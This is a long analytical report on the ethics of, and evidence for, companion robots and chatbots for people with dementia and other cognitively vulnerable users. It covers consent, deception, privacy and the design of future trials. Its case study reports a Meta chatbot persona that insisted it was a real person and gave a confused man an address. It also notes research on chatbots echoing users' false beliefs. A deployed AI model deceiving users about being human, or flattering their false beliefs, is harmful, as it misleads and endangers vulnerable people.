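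A software update can change a robot's personality without changing its body. Evidence of how such changes affect users comes mainly from chatbots. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analyses discussions in five Reddit communities for users of AI companions. Users' reactions to shutdowns and other changes depended on whom they held responsible and whether they thought the loss was permanent. People who post in such communities are probably more attached than most users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that a large enough update can feel like losing the companion. By analogy, an update could upset someone with dementia who recognises a robot by its voice and routines, but robot trials have not tested this.

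When a user dies, the family inherits a device that may hold years of private conversations. Sweatman reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what should happen to the robot and its data. A daughter might treasure her mother's stories, but the same data might include things her mother wanted nobody to hear. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) recommends planning how such data will be deleted or archived, and respecting any withdrawal of consent. It is simplest to ask users what they want when the robot arrives, and to ask again while they can still decide.

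### The cost of withholding a companion

Someone could avoid all these losses by never having a robot, but they would also miss its benefits. People adopt dogs they expect to outlive, and few would call this a mistake. When a storm cut the power to Worrell's house and ElliQ slumped forward, she was heartbroken and wondered whether it was foolish to care so much about a robot. She decided that it helped her and that she enjoyed it. Refusing her the robot to spare her a later loss would have denied her three years of company that she values.

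This reply is strongest for an adult who understands that the company may close and still wants the robot. It also depends on the robot doing some good, and the measured benefits for loneliness are small. It does not excuse a careless shutdown, because a company can prevent or soften much of the distress, whereas a dog's owner cannot stop the dog from growing old.

The choice is harder for a young child who cannot weigh having a friend now against suddenly losing it later. The psychologist interviewed in heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* doubts that robots are the right answer for children and stresses that autistic children need human contact. Parents who still want a robot can tell the child from the start that it is a machine that may stop working, and make sure the robot isn't the child's only regular company.

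Someone with dementia may forget why the robot is gone and look for it again every morning. Robotic pets such as PARO and the Joy for All cats are less likely to be lost in this way because they don't rely on a company's servers. The cats are also cheap enough for a care home to keep an identical spare.

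## Consent by proxy, assent and deception

Many participants in the robot trials, including people with dementia, could not legally consent, so a relative or parent agreed for them. Researchers then had to judge whether the participants themselves were willing.

### Capacity to make one decision

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, capacity concerns one decision at one time. People lack it if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of these things:

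- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate the decision, by any means.

The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each choice and of not choosing. A simple explanation or a picture is enough if the person can follow it, and they may need to remember it only for a short time. A man who agrees to a robot at lunch and has forgotten the conversation by supper may still have had capacity when he agreed.

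In its guidance *Mental Capacity Act*, the Health Research Authority (HRA) reminds researchers to presume that a person has capacity until they establish otherwise. An unwise choice does not show that someone lacks it. Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026), in *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, add that a diagnosis or a low cognitive test score alone does not show this either. They describe people with "marginal capacity", who can decide with help, for example from a friend who takes notes and talks through the pros and cons.

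Largent and colleagues also want researchers to assess capacity themselves instead of asking relatives or clinicians to judge it, but practice varies. In *Moving beyond 'safety' versus 'autonomy'*, a study of monitoring technology in dementia care, the researcher relied on guidance from staff and families, who advised that most residents could not give written consent.

The time of day also matters. Largent and colleagues suggest avoiding late afternoons, when symptoms can worsen. In the large Australian trial of the PARO seal, Moyle and colleagues held every session between 1 pm and 5 pm because agitation is commonly highest then. This timing suited a trial of agitation, but it meant assistants sought residents' agreement when some were probably least able to give it.

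### What a proxy should decide

A proxy can ask what the person would have chosen or what is best for the person now. Suppose a retired judge who always despised sentimentality now beams at a robotic cat. She would probably have chosen not to have the cat, but having it is probably best for her now.

English law uses both standards. In everyday care, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires carers to act in the person's best interests, which includes considering their past and present wishes, beliefs and values. For research, the researcher asks a relative or friend whether the person should take part and what the person would have wanted. According to the HRA, this "consultee" gives advice rather than consent, because nobody can consent to such research for an adult who lacks capacity. But if the consultee thinks the person would have refused, the researcher must accept that.

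Under the UN disability convention, the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities instead calls on states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making (*General comment No. 1*, 2014). With support, people keep the legal right to decide and get help using it, such as clearer information or a supporter they have chosen. The committee objects to tests like the English one because assessors apply them in a discriminatory way to disabled people and presume to know what is happening in someone else's mind. If nobody can establish what an adult wants, the committee prefers the "best interpretation of will and preferences" to a judgement about best interests. It still holds this position, and a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes the committee's recommendation that North Korea abolish guardianship and all substituted decision-making.

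Supported decision-making suits someone who can compare two robots when given pictures and plenty of time, but it is harder to apply to someone who cannot follow any explanation. Another person must then interpret smiles, gestures and old opinions, which comes close to asking what the person would have chosen. A daughter who says her father would love a robot may be right, but her confidence does not prove it. Paul Skowron, of York Law School, notes that the committee has given little guidance on what makes an interpretation "best", and warns against assuming that it means "true".

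### The rules for research

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last amended in October 2024) requires researchers to get permission from a legally authorised representative before enrolling someone who cannot consent, and to consider any preferences and values that person has expressed. The research must either be likely to benefit the person or involve only minimal risk and burden. If the person can assent, researchers must also seek assent, and they should respect dissent.

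The declaration allows research with especially vulnerable people only if it could not be done with less vulnerable people, or if excluding the more vulnerable group would worsen existing disparities. Most trials of talking companions excluded people with dementia, which avoided difficult questions about consent but left little evidence about how the devices affect them.

English law is more specific about refusal. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* forbids researchers to do anything to which a participant without capacity "appears to object", including by showing signs of resistance, unless the act is intended to protect the person from harm or to reduce pain or discomfort. A researcher testing PARO as a treatment for chronic pain might cite this exception to continue a session that a resident resisted. This would be a poor justification, because pushing the robot away is evidence that it is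 not comforting the resident at that moment.

### How the trials asked for agreement

In the Australian PARO trial, residents who could consent signed a form at enrolment, and next of kin signed for the others. Research assistants then obtained verbal assent from the resident at every session with a seal. Moyle and colleagues do not report how many residents signed for themselves, but few probably could, given average scores of 6.5 to 8.3 on a 30-point cognitive test.

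Asking at every session is good practice, but it is hard to tell from the published figures how often residents said no. Of the 459 people enrolled, 32 dropped out before the sessions began and were recorded as "refused/unavailable", which combines refusals with absences. Residents in the two seal groups later missed about 1,400 sessions. A separate count of refusals would have shown how often residents did not want a seal, and whether they turned down the toy more often than the robot.

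Moyle and colleagues describe assent to the sessions, but they also filmed residents, including those in usual care, who had no sessions. It is unclear whether anyone asked these residents before each recording. *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads*, a Swedish study of how carers help people with dementia to move, handled this better. The researchers asked for assent close to each recording and gave the person time to respond. They would not include anyone whose response was unclear or who seemed distressed.

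In the Japanese trial by Inoue and colleagues, families or guardians gave signed consent, and the researchers confirmed it verbally with residents where possible. Several staff members then checked each resident's willingness on the day. Staff who know a resident are less likely than a visiting researcher to misread a frown. But one of the trial's main outcomes was the burden on staff, so the staff had a reason to hope that residents would take part.

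In the Yale home study, families consented and children assented. Scassellati and colleagues do not describe asking the children again before each daily session. Young children may also not realise that they can refuse. *Helping Them Decide*, a review of research on children's assent, gives this as one reason they object less than adolescents. Researchers could let children practise refusing first, by showing them a stop card and ending a short game whenever they use it.

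### Process consent and its risks

*Process Consent and Research with Older Persons Living with Dementia* (Dewing, 2008) proposes a method for people who can no longer give informed consent. The researcher first gets permission from staff or relatives to approach the person, which does not count as proxy consent, and learns how the person looks and behaves when content. The researcher next finds out what the person can still decide and seeks initial consent with words, pictures or objects. In a study that involved filming, for example, Dewing let participants handle the video camera. The researcher then keeps checking that the person is still willing. *Providing appropriate health and social care for people with dementia*, a study of prisoners in England and Wales, used the same method and lists feedback as the final step.

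A researcher could let the resident hold a robotic seal while it is switched off before turning it on. With a talking robot, the researcher could record a sentence and play it back to show the person what recording means.

Turning away, distress and silence can all express dissent, but each can mean something else. A resident may turn away from glare or cry because of a sore hip. Silence is especially ambiguous. Between 78% and 91% of residents in each group of the Australian trial had a sensory deficit, such as poor hearing or sight, so some silent residents may have missed the question. Others may have been too apathetic to refuse.

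Overlooking a refusal imposes the robot on someone who does not want it. This is usually worse than seeing a refusal where there is none, which makes the person miss a session they might have enjoyed, so it makes sense to stop when in doubt. But a trial that permanently excludes everyone with unclear responses will lose many people with advanced dementia, and its results will apply mainly to those who communicate more easily. Researchers can avoid some of this by stopping for the day and trying again later.

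A high acceptance rate does not prove that people felt free to refuse. *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement* (Ames, To and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospital patients with dementia accepted 182 of 195 offers (93%) of a virtual reality headset, a soft doll with a heartbeat, or games projected on a table. An assistant judged assent from the patients' words, faces and posture, but the hospital had hired the same assistant to demonstrate the devices and increase their use. The researchers recorded sessions without identifying patients, so the 13 refusals could have come from many people or from one person who refused repeatedly.

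### A father who changes his mind

Suppose a man with dementia joins a trial of a robotic seal in England. His daughter, acting as his consultee, says that he loved dogs and would have wanted to take part. He strokes the seal and talks to it on Monday, but pushes it away on Wednesday.

The man's assent on Monday covered only that day's session. When he refuses the seal on Wednesday, the researcher should remove it, whatever his daughter has signed. It is harder to tell whether he is refusing one session or the whole trial, because he may be tired or in pain, or the seal may be in the way of his tea. The researcher can ask his daughter how he usually shows annoyance, and offer the seal again on Friday. But offering it every ten minutes until he gives in would not respect his refusal. The trial could set a limit in advance, such as withdrawing him after three refusals in a row.

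Suppose a man with dementia welcomes a robotic seal every day, but his daughter thinks he would have been ashamed to be seen with it. If she advises that he would have declined to take part in the research, the researchers must withdraw him. Either his present behaviour or his likely past wishes can therefore end his participation. Dewing criticises giving more weight to who someone was before dementia, because it implies that the person they are now is inferior.

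The research rule is still defensible, since nobody is entitled to use him as a participant and he may lose little by leaving the study. At home, taking away something he enjoys every day would be harder to justify, and the daughter can weigh how much he enjoys it now against the opinions he used to hold.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects her from liability for acts of care if she has taken reasonable steps to check his capacity, and reasonably believes that he lacks it and that the act is in his best interests. This protection would not cover holding the seal on his lap while he tries to push it off. The Act treats force against someone who resists as restraint, and protects her only when the restraint is necessary to prevent harm and proportionate to that harm.

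### What the proxy stands to gain

The daughter may want the robot for herself as well as for her father. It might give her an hour's rest, or reassure her that he has company when she cannot visit. In Inoue and colleagues' trial, more frequent PARO sessions significantly reduced the burden that staff reported but not the residents' symptoms. If the same happened at home, the daughter could reasonably think the robot was a success even though her father felt no better.

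These interests do not disqualify her. A rested daughter may be a kinder carer, and she probably knows her father better than anyone else. But Dewing cites evidence of conflict between people with dementia and their proxies, and reports that people with dementia often object to a carer consenting for them. Researchers surveyed in *Determining capacity of people with dementia to take part in research* also noted that families may have personal agendas, for instance when a trial offers hope of a cure.

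A researcher or care adviser can ask the daughter separately what her father would want and what she hopes to gain. If she would want the robot even if he ignored it, she should say so. A brother or friend might see it differently. The father may also be able to choose his own proxy. Largent and colleagues explain that choosing someone to decide often demands less of a person than deciding about the research.

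### Recording people who never agreed

A robot in someone's home can also record other people. Scassellati and colleagues at Yale collected 127 hours of data, including video and audio, from 12 families. They gave siblings robotic toys to keep them from interrupting the sessions. The paper reports consent from families and assent from minors, but does not specify whether this included siblings who were not taking part.

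Similar problems can arise in care homes. In the Australian trial, the videos showed other residents handling the PARO seal, some of whom may not have enrolled. The Japanese homes did not allow cameras, so Inoue and colleagues used an audio recorder in the common room. The recorder did not capture faces, but it could still pick up a private conversation at the next table.

A companion robot that listens all day might record who visits, what medicine the owner takes, and a family argument about money. A paid care worker may feel unable to object to the recording without risking their job. Largent and colleagues tell researchers to begin by asking whose data they will obtain. By that test, a grandson whose voice the robot regularly records could count as a research participant, even if the study is about his grandmother.

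The Yale robot played for at most 30 minutes a day, which limited the intrusion. Home robots could also have a visible recording light and a camera cover that visitors may close. These measures let people notice the recording and avoid it, but they do not obtain anyone's consent.

### Whether comfort from a robot is deceptive

Robert Sparrow argued in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that people benefit significantly from robot pets only if they deceive themselves about what the pets are. The owner feels loved by a robot that cannot love. Sparrow thinks people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that it is wrong to design robots that encourage such delusions. On this view, designers can wrong a user even if the robot makes the user feel better and the user never discovers the truth. Similarly, most people want their friends to care about them, and would feel cheated to learn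 that the friends had only been acting.

One reply to Sparrow's argument is that it does not apply if comfort, like pretend play, requires no false belief. A child can comfort a doll without believing that it is hungry, and adults cry at films about people who never existed. Jan Worrell grieved when her ElliQ lost power, although she knew it was a robot. But pretending depends on being able to tell pretence from reality. A young child or a person with dementia may lose track of the difference, especially if adults keep telling them that the robot missed them.

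A second reply is that someone with advanced dementia who can no longer tell animals from machines cannot have a duty to do so, and that comfort may be one of the few benefits others can still provide. This answers the claim that the user does something wrong, but staff and designers can still choose whether to mislead. Believing that PARO is alive can also cause distress, since a user may worry that nobody has fed it or grieve when its battery runs out. For that user, a soft toy or a simple explanation might be kinder.

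Disclosure is harder when the person forgets it. A carer can say "this is a robot" on Monday and find on Wednesday that the resident thinks it is a real seal. The carer can easily repeat the explanation if it does not upset her, and should answer honestly whenever she asks. If the truth distresses her each time, the carer need not correct her whenever she strokes the robot. Leaving her belief uncorrected is different from inventing a story to support it. In Inoue and colleagues' trial, staff told residents "PARO is here", which invited them to play without claiming that it was an animal.

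Deception is most serious when the truth would change the person's decision. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities treats deception by a supporter as a sign of undue influence. If the daughter tells her father that a robot with a microphone is an ordinary lamp, and he agrees to have it in the bedroom, he has not agreed to a microphone there. A hidden operator raises the same problem, because a child may tell a robot something they would not tell the adult controlling it. By comparison, a woman who briefly mistakes PARO for an animal while enjoying its fur has probably suffered little harm.

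### When a relative buys the robot

Research ethics rules generally do not apply when a relative buys a robot and sets it up at home. The table compares this situation with a research study for an adult in England who lacks capacity to decide about the robot.

| | Research trial | Robot set up by a relative |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An ethics committee must approve the research first | No ethics committee is involved |
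| Judging capacity | The researcher assesses it | The relative must take reasonable steps to check it |
| Objections | The researcher must stop, with limited exceptions | The relative decides how to respond, but the Act limits the use of force |
| Later loss of capacity | Earlier consent is generally no longer valid, so continuing requires approval and a consultee's advice | Nothing automatically prompts a new decision |

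The last row matters for companion robots because people may own them for years. A woman who understood what her robot recorded when she bought it at 78 may no longer understand this at 83. In a trial, the researchers would have to withdraw her or seek approval and advice to continue, but at home the robot may just keep recording.

An ethics committee can ask difficult questions before a trial begins, and the World Medical Association wants committees to be able to suspend research in progress. A family has no equivalent unless someone takes on the role. Committees do not guarantee good practice, however. One approved the Australian trial, whose published results report refusals and absences together.

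A relative can still adopt some of the same safeguards. The daughter could show her father the camera, ask him each day whether he wants the robot on, and write down his answers. She could also agree with her brother beforehand how many refusals would mean sending the robot back, and ask him to review the notes after a month.

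## How conversational AI differs from the robots that were tested

A daughter who wants company for her father can open a chatbot on a tablet he already owns instead of buying a robot. Each difference between the chatbot and the robots affects what we can predict about it from the robot trials. The last column of the table contains inferences from those trials, not findings about chatbots.

| | Robots in most trials | Chatbots | Effect on the evidence |
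|---|---|---|---|
| Language | None, or a limited script | Open-ended | The trials could not detect harm from false or unsuitable replies |
| Time | Short sessions for a few weeks | Any hour, possibly for years | The trials may understate both benefit and dependence |
| Other people | A therapist, carer or researcher nearby | Often nobody | The trials may overstate benefit and understate harm |
| Body | Something to hold or watch | A voice or a screen | Any benefit from touch does not carry over |
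| Updates | Mostly the same robot throughout | Behaviour can change at any time | Results go out of date sooner |
| Purpose | Therapy or comfort | Often general use, sometimes with a commercial interest in long conversations | The trials may understate overuse |

Some robots are more like chatbots than others. The tabletop companion ElliQ talks at any hour and changes with updates, so results for it would carry over to chatbots better than results for the robotic seal PARO, but ElliQ has no published randomised trial.

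Open-ended conversation can greatly lengthen sessions. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviews 40 studies of chatbots and talking robots. In one, researchers upgraded a system for residents in long-term care to the language model GPT-3.5, and the average session grew from under 3 minutes to almost 54. Chan and colleagues stress that this shows engagement, not benefit. Because sessions can be so much longer, 15-minute sessions with PARO are a poor guide to such a system's benefits or harms.

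Longer use could make it harder to take the system away. Chan and colleagues describe a Hong Kong trial of the humanoid companion robot Kabochan with 103 nursing home residents. Their symptoms became more severe after researchers removed the robot (p = 0.003), perhaps because a benefit had ended or because the residents had become dependent on it.

Conversational AI's lack of a body probably matters less for conversation than for comfort. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) describes a dementia-care study by Lima and colleagues that compared a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a robot. Verbal engagement was above 94% with all three. The robot took the most mental effort to use, because people had to say a particular name to get it to respond.

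A more serious difference is that people can use conversational AI with no one else present. A therapist can repeat a question, notice distress or end the session. Qiu and colleagues list problems that older Swedish adults had with GPT-3.5, including frequent interruptions, incoherent replies and outdated information. A facilitator could correct these mistakes, but a confused person who is alone might believe them.

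Companies may also want people to keep talking to their chatbots. In the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reports that current and former Meta employees thought the company's chatbot rules reflected an emphasis on boosting engagement. Robot makers can have the same incentive, but a clinical trial limits its effect by fixing the number of sessions.

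### Harms that depend on language

PARO can annoy or frighten someone, but unlike a chatbot, it can't give them false information. People with impaired memory or judgement are less able to check what a chatbot tells them.

A chatbot may agree with a user's false belief. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which chatbots tended to echo users' beliefs at the expense of the truth. Suppose a woman with dementia tells a chatbot that her carer has stolen her purse. Someone with a better memory might recall leaving it in the kitchen, but she may not, and a sympathetic reply that assumes the theft happened could turn a passing suspicion into a reason to refuse care. Flatly contradicting her could upset her, so a better reply would acknowledge the worry and suggest looking for the purse with someone she trusts.

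Wrong instructions can do harm more quickly. If a man can't remember whether he has taken his tablets, a chatbot's wrong guess may lead him to take a second dose. Meta's internal rules, which Horwitz saw, did not require chatbots to be accurate. They listed as acceptable a reply recommending healing crystals for advanced colon cancer. A cognitively vulnerable user might believe that advice, though most adults would dismiss it.

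These examples show how harm could happen, but they don't measure how often it does. Qiu and colleagues found that few studies of care robots that use language models systematically report failures.

A chatbot can also claim to be human, which removes an obvious reason to doubt it. *AI-Care* (2026) describes a pilot in which four people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia tried a chatbot for calendars and to-do lists. The researchers then asked participants whether it seemed like a real person. The question is sensible, but learning how often users become confused would require many more people and much longer use.

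### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to meet a chatbot. He had suffered a stroke in 2017, and his family told Reuters that he never regained the mental focus he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

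One man's family gave Reuters the full transcript of his chats with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta had created for Facebook Messenger. His messages were often garbled, and he told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. It flirted with him and suggested they meet. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a New York address and a door code.

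The chat began with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the persona's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the persona's picture.

On the evening of 25 March, Wongbandue left home with a suitcase to catch a train. He fell near a university car park about two miles away and died three days later. The death certificate gives the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck".

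Other parts of the story are inference. He almost certainly believed a woman was waiting for him, since he asked for her address and left despite his family's objections. His daughter thinks he would probably have doubted this if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. She may well be right, but nobody can test it.

The connection between the chatbot and the fall is less certain. Horwitz describes Wongbandue rushing in the dark, but cites no witness who saw why he fell. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an incident report that is at least partly AI-generated, calls the death "a direct consequence" of the system's outputs. This goes further than the evidence. The chatbot gave him a reason to make the journey on which he died, but it may not have been the only cause of the fall.

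The case also shows that having people nearby may not be enough. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his son called the police. But the family learned about the chatbot only when they looked at his phone the next day. A carer can see a robotic seal on someone's lap, whereas a conversation on a phone is usually private.

Meta declined to comment on the death. One case can't establish how common such harm is, but this one shows that adults are also at risk. Robert Mahari of Stanford University made this point in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), and worried that policymakers would focus too much on age checks, which Wongbandue would have passed.

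### Studies of people with cognitive impairment

Care homes are already using conversational AI with little evidence that it helps. Dementia Researcher's *Free AI Companion Phones for UK Dementia Research* (2026) describes Amical, a telephone without a screen or buttons that lets people with cognitive impairment talk to an AI companion by picking up the handset. More than 80 care facilities in Québec have it, but the article calls the evidence thin. It cites a review, probably *Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models*, of nine studies with a median of 12 participants. The review found no study of how effective such a chatbot was in full operation.

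*Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) reports a home study of robot-led cognitive stimulation therapy, an established dementia treatment that uses structured conversation and mental activities. Nine people with dementia each had a small Misty robot and a tablet at home for a week. The robot might show pictures of famous landmarks and ask about past travels in one session, and ask the person to complete a proverb in another. The researchers generated all of the robot's speech in advance, so the robot was closer to the scripted ones in earlier trials than to an open-ended chatbot.

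Participants completed 31 sessions, about half of the 63 planned. But one man did eight of these, including three on the first day, and participants used the robot on only 26 of 63 participant-days (41%). Six of the nine participants had at least two sessions that week. Akinrintoyo and Salomons compare this with an earlier trial of carer-led therapy, in which only 40% of pairs managed two sessions a week. The comparison favors the robot because it covers only the first week, when the robot was new.

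The robot was supposed to work without an operator, but it depended on carers, who were present for 16 of the 31 sessions. The most common reason for missing a session was that no carer was available (10 of 37 missed sessions), followed by technical failures (8). A 98-year-old man who lived alone completed no sessions because his children visited only occasionally. One woman struggled with the swipe that unlocked the tablet, which would also keep her from using a chatbot.

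The study did not test whether the robot improved cognition, and it had no comparison group. All nine participants could give informed consent, so people with more severe dementia might need even more help.

Several participants complained that the robot felt scripted and did not react to their answers. A language model could react, but the researchers could not check every sentence beforehand. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) found a similar trade-off in interviews with older adults with cognitive impairment. The chatbot's conversations were more natural and satisfying when it was prompted one step at a time, but it covered symptoms less reliably than when it was given the full script.

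*Factors Influencing Conversational Engagement in Robot-Delivered Individual Cognitive Stimulation Therapy* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026), a companion paper, analyses 27 recorded sessions with eight of the participants. They spoke for an average of 17.3 seconds when answering personal questions, such as what work they used to do, and 10.1 seconds when answering generic ones, such as what curtains and lamps have in common. This is a difference in engagement, and most people would say more about their career than about curtains whether a robot or a person asked.

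People who completed few sessions had been slower to answer in their first session (2.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.6). A voice chatbot that treats two seconds of silence as the end of a turn would often interrupt the people who find conversation hardest.

*Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026), a UK-Japan study, did use robots with language models. In London, 17 older adults tried a robot in focus groups, and in Osaka, eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment had one at home for a week. Participants thought it could support lonely older people. But they cared about how fast it replied, how well it took turns and how much control they had, and they worried about privacy and the loss of human contact. The study examined whether people would accept the robot, not whether it made them less lonely. A week is also too short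 to show whether the patients would keep using it.

Chan and colleagues searched for studies up to March 2026 and found no randomised evidence on whether language-model systems work better than usual care for people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. There is some evidence for other chatbots. A telephone service tested with 80 people improved memory and reduced depression, but did not change attention or language. In a trial with 123 rural older adults at risk of dementia, a chatbot app improved cognition. People who used the app more improved more, but this may be because better cognition made it easier to use.

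The largest trial in Chan's review tested an automated programme with 274 carers and found that it reduced their depression (d = 0.37) and burden (d = 0.34) after a month. This is direct evidence that such software can help carers, but it is not evidence that people with dementia can use it safely. No randomised result in the review had a low overall risk of bias.

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger, planned trial in *An LLM-supported just-in-time adaptive intervention delivered by a socially assistive robot*. It is a randomised trial of cognitive training for people with mild cognitive impairment, with blinded assessors. The trial will test a language model inside a robot, so even a good result would apply to chatbots partly by analogy.

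### Autistic users and other groups

Noora is a chatbot that helps autistic people practise empathetic replies. It makes a statement, the user replies, and it responds to the reply. Koegel and Ponder report a randomised trial of Noora with 30 participants in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*. Half of the participants did ten exercises a day, five days a week, for four weeks, while the others waited.

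PsyPost's *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication* reports benefits in conversation with people, which would be direct evidence that skills practiced with a chatbot transfer. But the waiting group did no exercises, so 200 rounds of practice with a person or a workbook might have helped just as much. The result is also weak evidence about AI companions, because the researchers wrote and checked the opening statements of the chatbot, Noora, in advance, and Koegel told PsyPost that it was not meant to replace a friend or hold open-ended conversations. Participants were aged 11 to 35, and many autistic people of that age are not cognitively vulnerable.

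Younger children have also learned from a chatbot. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* describes a trial by Dong and colleagues in which kindergarteners with attention-deficit disorder read books with either a ChatGPT-4 chatbot or a parent. The chatbot group improved more in vocabulary and reading characters. Reading with a parent is a good active control, but a vocabulary test does not measure what the child may lose by spending less time with the parent.

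Hu, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Day-to-Day Experiences of Users with Traumatic Brain Injury*, gave nine adults an Amazon Alexa speaker for four weeks. The participants used it for routines, memory and mental health, but had problems with accessibility. None of these studies focused on people with intellectual disability, so applying the results to that group requires a further analogy.

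### The MIT and OpenAI study

The largest of these studies of loneliness and dependence involved adults from the general population. Fang and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were 39.9 years old on average, and nearly half worked full-time. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

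People who used the chatbot for longer each day had worse outcomes after four weeks, even when the researchers adjusted for starting scores. The table gives the regression coefficients, all with p < 0.0001.

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 0.04 |

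If the unit is one minute a day, as in the paper's plots, ten extra minutes a day was associated with loneliness that was 0.3 points higher. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

Overall, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks (both coefficients were −0.02). No group went without a chatbot, so these changes may have had other causes, such as holidays.

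The researchers randomly assigned people to a text, neutral-voice or expressive-voice chatbot. Emotional dependence was lower with the neutral voice (−0.07) and the expressive voice (−0.11) than with text, and loneliness was also slightly lower with both. However, these estimates adjust for time spent, which can bias the comparison because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. People averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.35 with text.

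The dependence scale measured how distressed people felt when apart from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. It did not test whether people were worse off without the chatbot, which is what dependence means in the robot comparisons. Scores were low, averaging 1.45 after the first week.

The study's results may not apply to people with dementia. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum, whereas the care residents who talked to GPT-3.5 averaged almost 54 minutes a session. Older participants reported somewhat more dependence, but this was an exploratory result in a mostly middle-aged sample. It is a good reason to study older users, but it isn't evidence about people with cognitive impairment.

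### How far the analogy holds

The robot trials are the best available precedent in one important respect, because they studied vulnerable users. Researchers have randomly assigned people with dementia and autistic children to robots, sometimes with good active controls, while the MIT and OpenAI study tested conversational AI on adults from the general population. Reviewers already group the two technologies. Satake and colleagues pooled social robots with chatbots, and Chan and colleagues count talking robots as conversational AI. Some problems in the robot trials also have little to do with the robot's body. Novelty can fade with any device, and a friendly researcher can improve someone's mood whether they bring a robot or a tablet.

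The case against carrying over the effect sizes is stronger. Kim and Jeon's average effect on dementia symptoms comes partly from robot animals that people could stroke and that never spoke. The benefit was uncertain even for another care home using similar robots. It is more uncertain for a chatbot, and nobody knows by how much. A chatbot might help more than a robot because it can hold a real conversation, or do more harm for the same reason. PARO's safety record is not evidence that a chatbot will give safe advice about medication.

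Human conversation may be a closer precedent than robots for some chatbots. *AI-CONECT* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built to follow the protocol of an earlier trial, in which structured conversations with human interviewers helped older adults with mild cognitive impairment. The chatbot can cover the same topics, but participants in the earlier trial may have benefited from talking to someone who was interested in them, so the chatbot needs its own trial.

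A care home manager considering an AI telephone should not expect it to deliver the average benefit found in the robot trials. Judging by the robots, residents' enthusiasm in the first week may not last. She should also plan for staff to help residents use it, since even the robot in the Co-STAR study, which needed no operator, often went unused when no carer was there.

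## How to evaluate conversational AI for cognitively vulnerable users

A voice companion for people with mild dementia might be a speaker that runs on a language model, remembers earlier conversations and sometimes speaks first. Its maker might claim that it improves mood. Existing trials provide little evidence about such a claim. Chan and colleagues found only one randomised study of a voice-only system for people with dementia.

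The closest precedents are small studies. *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* describes an unblinded 12-week trial in which 15 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment used a programme on an Amazon Alexa device and 15 had enhanced usual care. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes eight people with early-stage dementia who tried MindTalker, a companion based on GPT-4, for about a month. The participants enjoyed the novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation. Another pilot of voice assistants, *Evaluating Older Adults’ Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions*, excluded anyone with memory loss.

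A better trial could take place in supported housing, with about 15 residents taking part at each site for 12 weeks.

### Choosing the comparison groups

| Comparison group | What residents receive | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted voice programme | The same speaker and voice, with fixed greetings, quizzes and reminders | The effect of open-ended conversation |
| Human phone calls | Calls of equal length from a trained caller | The difference between software and a person |
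| Usual care | Nothing new until the trial ends | The effect of the whole package, including visits to install the speaker |

The conversational AI should be compared mainly with the scripted programme, which serves the same purpose as the switched-off seal in the Australian PARO trial. The Alexa programme is a good model for the script. A psychologist helped each participant and their care partner choose two or three personal goals, and researchers then entered matching content into the software. Both speakers should start conversations equally often, and staff should give residents the same help with each.

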